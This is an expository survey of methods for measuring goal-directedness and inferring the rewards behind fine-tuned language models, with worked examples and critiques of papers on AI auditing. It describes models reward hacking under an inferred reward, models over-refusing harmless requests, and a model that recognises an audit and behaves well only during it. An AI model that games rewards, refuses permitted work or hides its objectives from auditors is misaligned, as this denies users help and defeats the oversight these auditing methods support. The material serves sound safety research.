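One could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but this wouldn't explain why it falls along a parabola, and Newton's laws do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a Bayesian comparison. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal together with a procedure for pursuing it. If both descriptions have a prior probability of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives:

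$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly ahead. Under the agent description, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was over 200 million times more probable under the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent description, so the posterior probability that it was an agent was 99.9%.

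The answer depends on which goals the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal explained this path about a trillion times worse than describing it as a device, while describing it as an agent that occasionally changes its goal explained the path about 700 trillion times better than the device description. The possible goals there were just four balloons, and nobody has such a short and complete list for a language model.

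A system can count as an agent in this sense without planning. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A description of its weights would be very long, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing its mechanism is about as simple as describing its goal.

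### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal explains behaviour. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two ways of predicting a system's actions. One assumes that the system pursues a reward function R, and the other guesses at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\alpha(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

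Here π is the system's actual policy, |A| is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\alpha$ is the maximum-entropy policy for R with rationality coefficient α.

In their example, a mouse can tell whether cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. R is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also assigns this move a probability of 80%, which happens at α = 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling R halves the best α and leaves MEG unchanged.

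The coefficient α can be negative, so a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The score alone doesn't distinguish seeking something from avoiding it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a sign to do so.

A high reward is also weaker evidence of a goal when the goal is easy to reach. In a small gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area and computed the best policy for each size. These policies' MEG for the true reward fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

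If the auditor doesn't know R, MEG is the highest score among a chosen class of reward functions, so it depends on the class. If R may depend directly on the system's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some reward function gives the highest reward to exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. One could instead score it on the effects of that text, such as changes in a reader's opinions, but computing MEG would then require running many different policies and measuring their effects.

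### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Methods for language models get around this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. As in direct preference optimisation, the inferred reward is β times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show how to learn this ratio from samples alone. An auditor takes one reply to the same prompt from each model and shuffles them. If the fine-tuned model has reached its target, the probability that it wrote $y_1$ and the original wrote $y_2$ is:

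$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi^*(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2) + \pi^*(y_2)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference probabilities and the constant Z cancel. In the earlier example with three replies, the third reply had a reward of 3 and the first had a reward of 0. If an auditor sees these two replies, one from each model, the probability that the fine-tuned model wrote the third is σ(3), or 95%, at β = 1. Learning to tell the two models apart is therefore equivalent to learning the reward, up to the factor β and a constant for each prompt.

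The log ratio of two models' probabilities exists whenever both models can produce the same replies. If someone fine-tuned a model to imitate randomly chosen texts, the calculation would still give a "reward". Finding a reward that explains the change from fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the model pursues an objective.

The inferred reward can also differ from the one used in training. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test, answers of 1 and 2 earned the same reward, yet nearly all the ordinary runs collapsed onto one of them. If the original model gave answer 1 60% of the time and answer 2 40% of the time, and the fine-tuned model gave them 99% and 1% of the time, the formula would assign answer 1 a reward 4.2β higher than answer 2. This correctly describes how the model changed, but the reward used in training had no such difference.

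### A first attempt on toxicity

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from the models' outputs. Each training pair consisted of a non-toxic output from the fine-tuned model and a toxic one from the original. They scored each text using a linear layer on top of the original model's internal representation. If x is the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's score, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so wrong rankings have twice the weight.

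The recovered rewards classified texts as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. This was slightly better than the true reward model, which shows that the recovered rewards were not perfect copies, since a perfect copy would have had the same accuracy. The training pairs also contained part of the answer, because choosing them required knowing which outputs were toxic. An auditor who didn't already suspect that the fine-tuning was about toxicity couldn't have sorted the outputs this way.

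### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replace the single recovered reward with a posterior. Their procedure has these steps:

1. The original model and the fine-tuned model each continue the same prompts by about 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. A language model's internal representation of each continuation o, averaged over its tokens, gives a list of features φ(o). The reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(o).
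3. The method treats the fine-tuned model's continuation $o^+$ as preferred to the original's continuation $o^-$, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero.
4. Variational inference fits a Gaussian q, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight.
5. The auditor splits the data into five equal rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.
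6. The auditor tests whether the reward becomes more uncertain on unusual texts.
7. As an optional last step, the auditor fine-tunes the original model again using the posterior's average reward, and compares the result with fine-tuning on the true reward.

Step 4 maximises an ordinary ELBO, which is simpler than the AVRIL-based objective that Cai and colleagues use for text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\alpha\, \theta \cdot (\phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-))\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta))$$

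The calculation with shuffled replies gives a reason to use the Bradley–Terry formula here, even though nobody judged the continuations. The formula is the right likelihood if fine-tuning reached its target and the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

In the main experiments, a toxicity classifier provided the true reward. On high-risk prompts, between 12% and 26% of the original models' continuations were toxic, and fine-tuning reduced this to 2% or less for most models. Bou and colleagues then repeated the audit with a reward model for helpfulness. In the table, pairwise accuracy is how often the inferred reward ranks the fine-tuned model's continuation higher. AUROC is the probability that the inferred reward scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance.

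| Task and model | Pairwise accuracy | Single-text AUROC | Log determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 3.2 1B | 75.2% | 0.83 | −897 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 0.92 | −1,285 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.5% | 0.70 | −778 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 0.70 | −1,184 |

The larger model improved the toxicity results but barely changed the helpfulness results. Helpfulness is less clear-cut than toxicity, and a weighted sum of fixed features may not represent it well.

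Pairwise accuracy has a ceiling, because the two models often write similar text. If a quarter of the original model's continuations are toxic and none of the fine-tuned model's are, a judge who can only see whether a text is toxic would identify the fine-tuned model's continuation in 62.5% of pairs. The inferred reward does better than this, so it must also depend on finer differences in toxicity or on other changes, such as a change of style, but we can't tell which from its accuracy.

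The reported calibration is also hard to interpret. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, it gives the correct answer a probability below 0.5, so the squared error is at least 0.25. For toxicity with the smaller model, 24.8% of rankings were wrong, so the average squared error for the same predictions must be at least 0.062, but Bou and colleagues report 0.053. Rescaling the probabilities before measuring calibration could explain the difference.

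Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished the resulting outputs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and close to chance for an ordinary toxicity score. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. Bou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method can detect where its reward is unreliable.

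A correlation this high mostly follows from the form of the model. If the weights have independent standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the variance of the reward is:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\theta \cdot \phi(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \phi_j(o)^2$$

Any text with unusually large features therefore has a large variance, even under the prior. The variance is useful for finding unusual texts, but this test doesn't show that the reward is wrong on those texts or that the uncertainty is the right size.

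### What a shrinking posterior shows

Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by the log determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of $\log \sigma_j^2$ over all the weights. This sum fell in every round, which they interpret as a systematic reduction in non-identifiability. But, as in the column of cells, a posterior can narrow even when the model it is based on is wrong.

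Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more likely to recommend a certain product on most prompts and less likely on the rest. Among pairs of replies in which only one of the two models recommends the product, it is the fine-tuned model in 90% of cases. If an auditor fits a single weight for recommending the product, with α = 1, the estimate approaches log 9, or about 2.2. Its standard deviation is about 0.33 after 100 such pairs and 0.03 after 10,000. The auditor becomes almost certain of a single positive preference, although the model's preference is negative on some prompts.

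The approximation can also hide ambiguity that is present in the exact posterior. If fine-tuning makes replies shorter and more polite, always in the same proportion, the data can only determine the sum of the two weights. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the exact posterior standard deviation of their difference stays at its prior value of 1.41, however much data is added. A Gaussian with independent weights can't represent a narrow distribution for the sum and a wide one for the difference. Because variational inference uses the reverse KL divergence, it narrows both weights to fit the sum. Once each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the approximation puts the standard deviation of the difference at 0.14. The log determinant then falls furthest below its exact value when two explanations are hardest to separate.

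Bou and colleagues also compared one round of inference with five, using Llama 3.2 1B on toxicity:

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Single-text AUROC | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

They attribute the narrower posterior to updating in rounds. In exact Bayesian inference, however, the number of rounds makes no difference:

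$$p(\theta \mid D_1, \dots, D_5) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{5} p(D_k \mid \theta)$$

Multiplying in all five likelihoods at once gives the same posterior as multiplying them in one at a time, so the gap must come from a difference in the data or from the approximation. Each round had 3,000 optimisation steps, so five rounds had 15,000. Bou and colleagues don't state whether the single round used all the data or only a fifth of it.

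If the single round used a fifth of the data, the extra data could explain most of the gap. Llama 3.2 1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the reward has 2,048 weights. This rough estimate assumes that every weight has a prior variance of 1 and that the data are equally informative about each. A log determinant of −196 means that each variance has fallen to 0.91, which raises its inverse, the precision, from 1 to 1.10. Five such rounds would raise the precision to 1.50 and bring the log determinant to about −830, not far from the reported −897. If the single round used all the data, its optimisation may have stopped too early. Neither explanation shows that updating in rounds resolves ambiguity.

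The size of the log determinant is also misleading, because it sums small changes across thousands of weights. A value of −897 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.80 per weight, compared with 0.95 at −196, so the additional rounds reduced the typical standard deviation by only about 16%. Llama 3.1 8B has a lower log determinant of −1,285, but it has 4,096 of these weights. Its typical standard deviation is 0.85, so its posterior is slightly wider per weight. Bou and colleagues treat the lower total as evidence that larger models make rewards easier to identify.

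### Retraining on the inferred reward

Retraining the original model on the inferred reward is a more demanding test, because it shows what happens when a policy is optimized for that reward. In the toxicity task, the inferred rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, averaged over five runs. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, with the retrained model avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And".

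If the single round in the comparison above was this first round, a reward with 76% pairwise accuracy still failed badly under optimisation. Measuring accuracy on existing outputs did not reveal the problem, because neither model had written fragments like these. Bou and colleagues report retraining results only for toxicity, so the weaker helpfulness reward lacks this check.

Beigi and colleagues tested retraining more widely, with five existing reward models as the true rewards and Llama 2 7B as the original model. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, compares five shuffled replies instead of two. A network with 98 million parameters learns to pick the fine-tuned model's reply from among four replies by the original model. Unlike the Alignment Auditor, the method scores each reply together with its prompt and returns a single reward rather than a posterior.

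The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The introduction to *IR³* claims at least 0.89 in every case, but this was the best of the five results.) The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons. After retraining, GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's outputs to the fine-tuned model's in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that it had no overall preference. A separate comparison included two methods that don't learn a separate reward:

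| Model | KL divergence from fine-tuned model | True reward | Win rate against fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the fine-tuned model | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Retraining on the inferred reward recovered 94% of the increase in true reward, but the resulting model's KL divergence was still about half the original's. A model can therefore score almost as well as the fine-tuned one and still write noticeably different replies. DPO, which treated the fine-tuned model's outputs as preferred to the original's, came closer on all three measures. Retraining shows that the inferred reward is enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, but not that it is the only reward that would do so or that the fine-tuned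 model represents anything like it internally.

Beigi and colleagues use an explicit reward mainly because they can break it into parts. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each score then becomes a sum of contributions from these features. Given 100 to 500 examples of reward hacking, the method looks for features that contribute much more than usual to these examples' scores. It found 22 such features for needlessly long replies, including restatement and padding, and 19 for excessive caution, including stock refusals.

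Fine-tuning the model again with a penalty on the second group reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is useful evidence that the features were related to the unwanted behaviour. But someone had to recognise that behaviour first to supply the examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against hacking that nobody anticipated.

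### Concealed and context-dependent objectives

The Alignment Auditor's experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, very short continuations and a true reward that the experimenters knew. This knowledge let the experimenters check the method, but an auditor who needed the method wouldn't know the true reward. The auditor could still retrain the original model and compare it with the fine-tuned one, but only on prompts they thought to try.

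Context-dependent objectives are especially difficult for the Auditor because its reward scores a continuation without the prompt. Instructions for disabling an alarm might be a good reply to a homeowner and a bad one to a burglar, but would get the same score either way. The uncertainty estimate also leaves out the prompt, so its variance stays low when a reply with ordinary features follows a strange prompt.

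The reward in *IR³* depends on the prompt, but the auditor still has to sample the prompts on which the model behaves differently. If these make up one in 100,000, an audit of 50,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A model that can recognise an audit might behave well throughout it, and more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help.

Comparing two models also leaves out whatever they have in common. If the original model already had an unwanted tendency and fine-tuning didn't change it, the tendency cancels out of the log ratio and has no effect on the inferred reward. An auditor who has only the final model can't make the comparison.

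MacDermott and colleagues face a similar problem, since MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations where the system was observed. They suggest changing the environment and checking whether the same goal still predicts what the system does. They also hope to compute MEG for reward functions that take a network's internal states as input, which would add evidence from inside the system. The sparse autoencoder in *IR³* decomposes the reward network that the auditor trained, not the language model under audit, so it doesn't provide such evidence.
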